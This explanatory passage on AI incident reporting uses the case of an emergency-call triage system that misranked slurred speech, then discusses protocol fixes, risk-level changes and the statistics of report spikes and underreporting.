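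The provider's engineers replay the call and find that the system misheard most of it. One death doesn't show how often this happens, so they test the system on 400 recordings of slurred speech and 400 ordinary calls of similar urgency. It ranks 60 of the slurred calls too low (15%) but only 12 of the ordinary ones (3%). The system's overall error rate was acceptable in the original test because that test contained hardly any slurred speech.

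The provider could immediately send every unclear call to a human operator. It would also add slurred speech to its protocol, with a separate pass mark so that the system couldn't pass by doing well only on ordinary calls. National authorities must tell the Commission about every serious incident, so the Commission could ask the makers of similar systems to run the same 400 recordings, a step that was missing between United and TWA in 1974.

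The incident wouldn't change the system's risk level, because the level was already high. But if the city had been using an ordinary transcription program meant for office meetings, that program should move up to high-risk. If reports showed many cities doing the same, the regulator could warn all of them and the program's maker.

Regulators should be careful about changing a level just because reports have jumped. If a type of system normally produces two reports a year, the chance of seeing seven or more in a year with no real change is about 0.5%. A regulator that watches 1,000 such types would therefore see four or five of these jumps every year by luck alone. A jump is a good reason to order a new test, and the result can then decide the level.

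An absence of reports is even weaker evidence for moving a system to a lower risk tier. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 uses with no reports suggest a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, but only if users report every failure. If they report only one in ten, the rate could still be 1 in 10,000.
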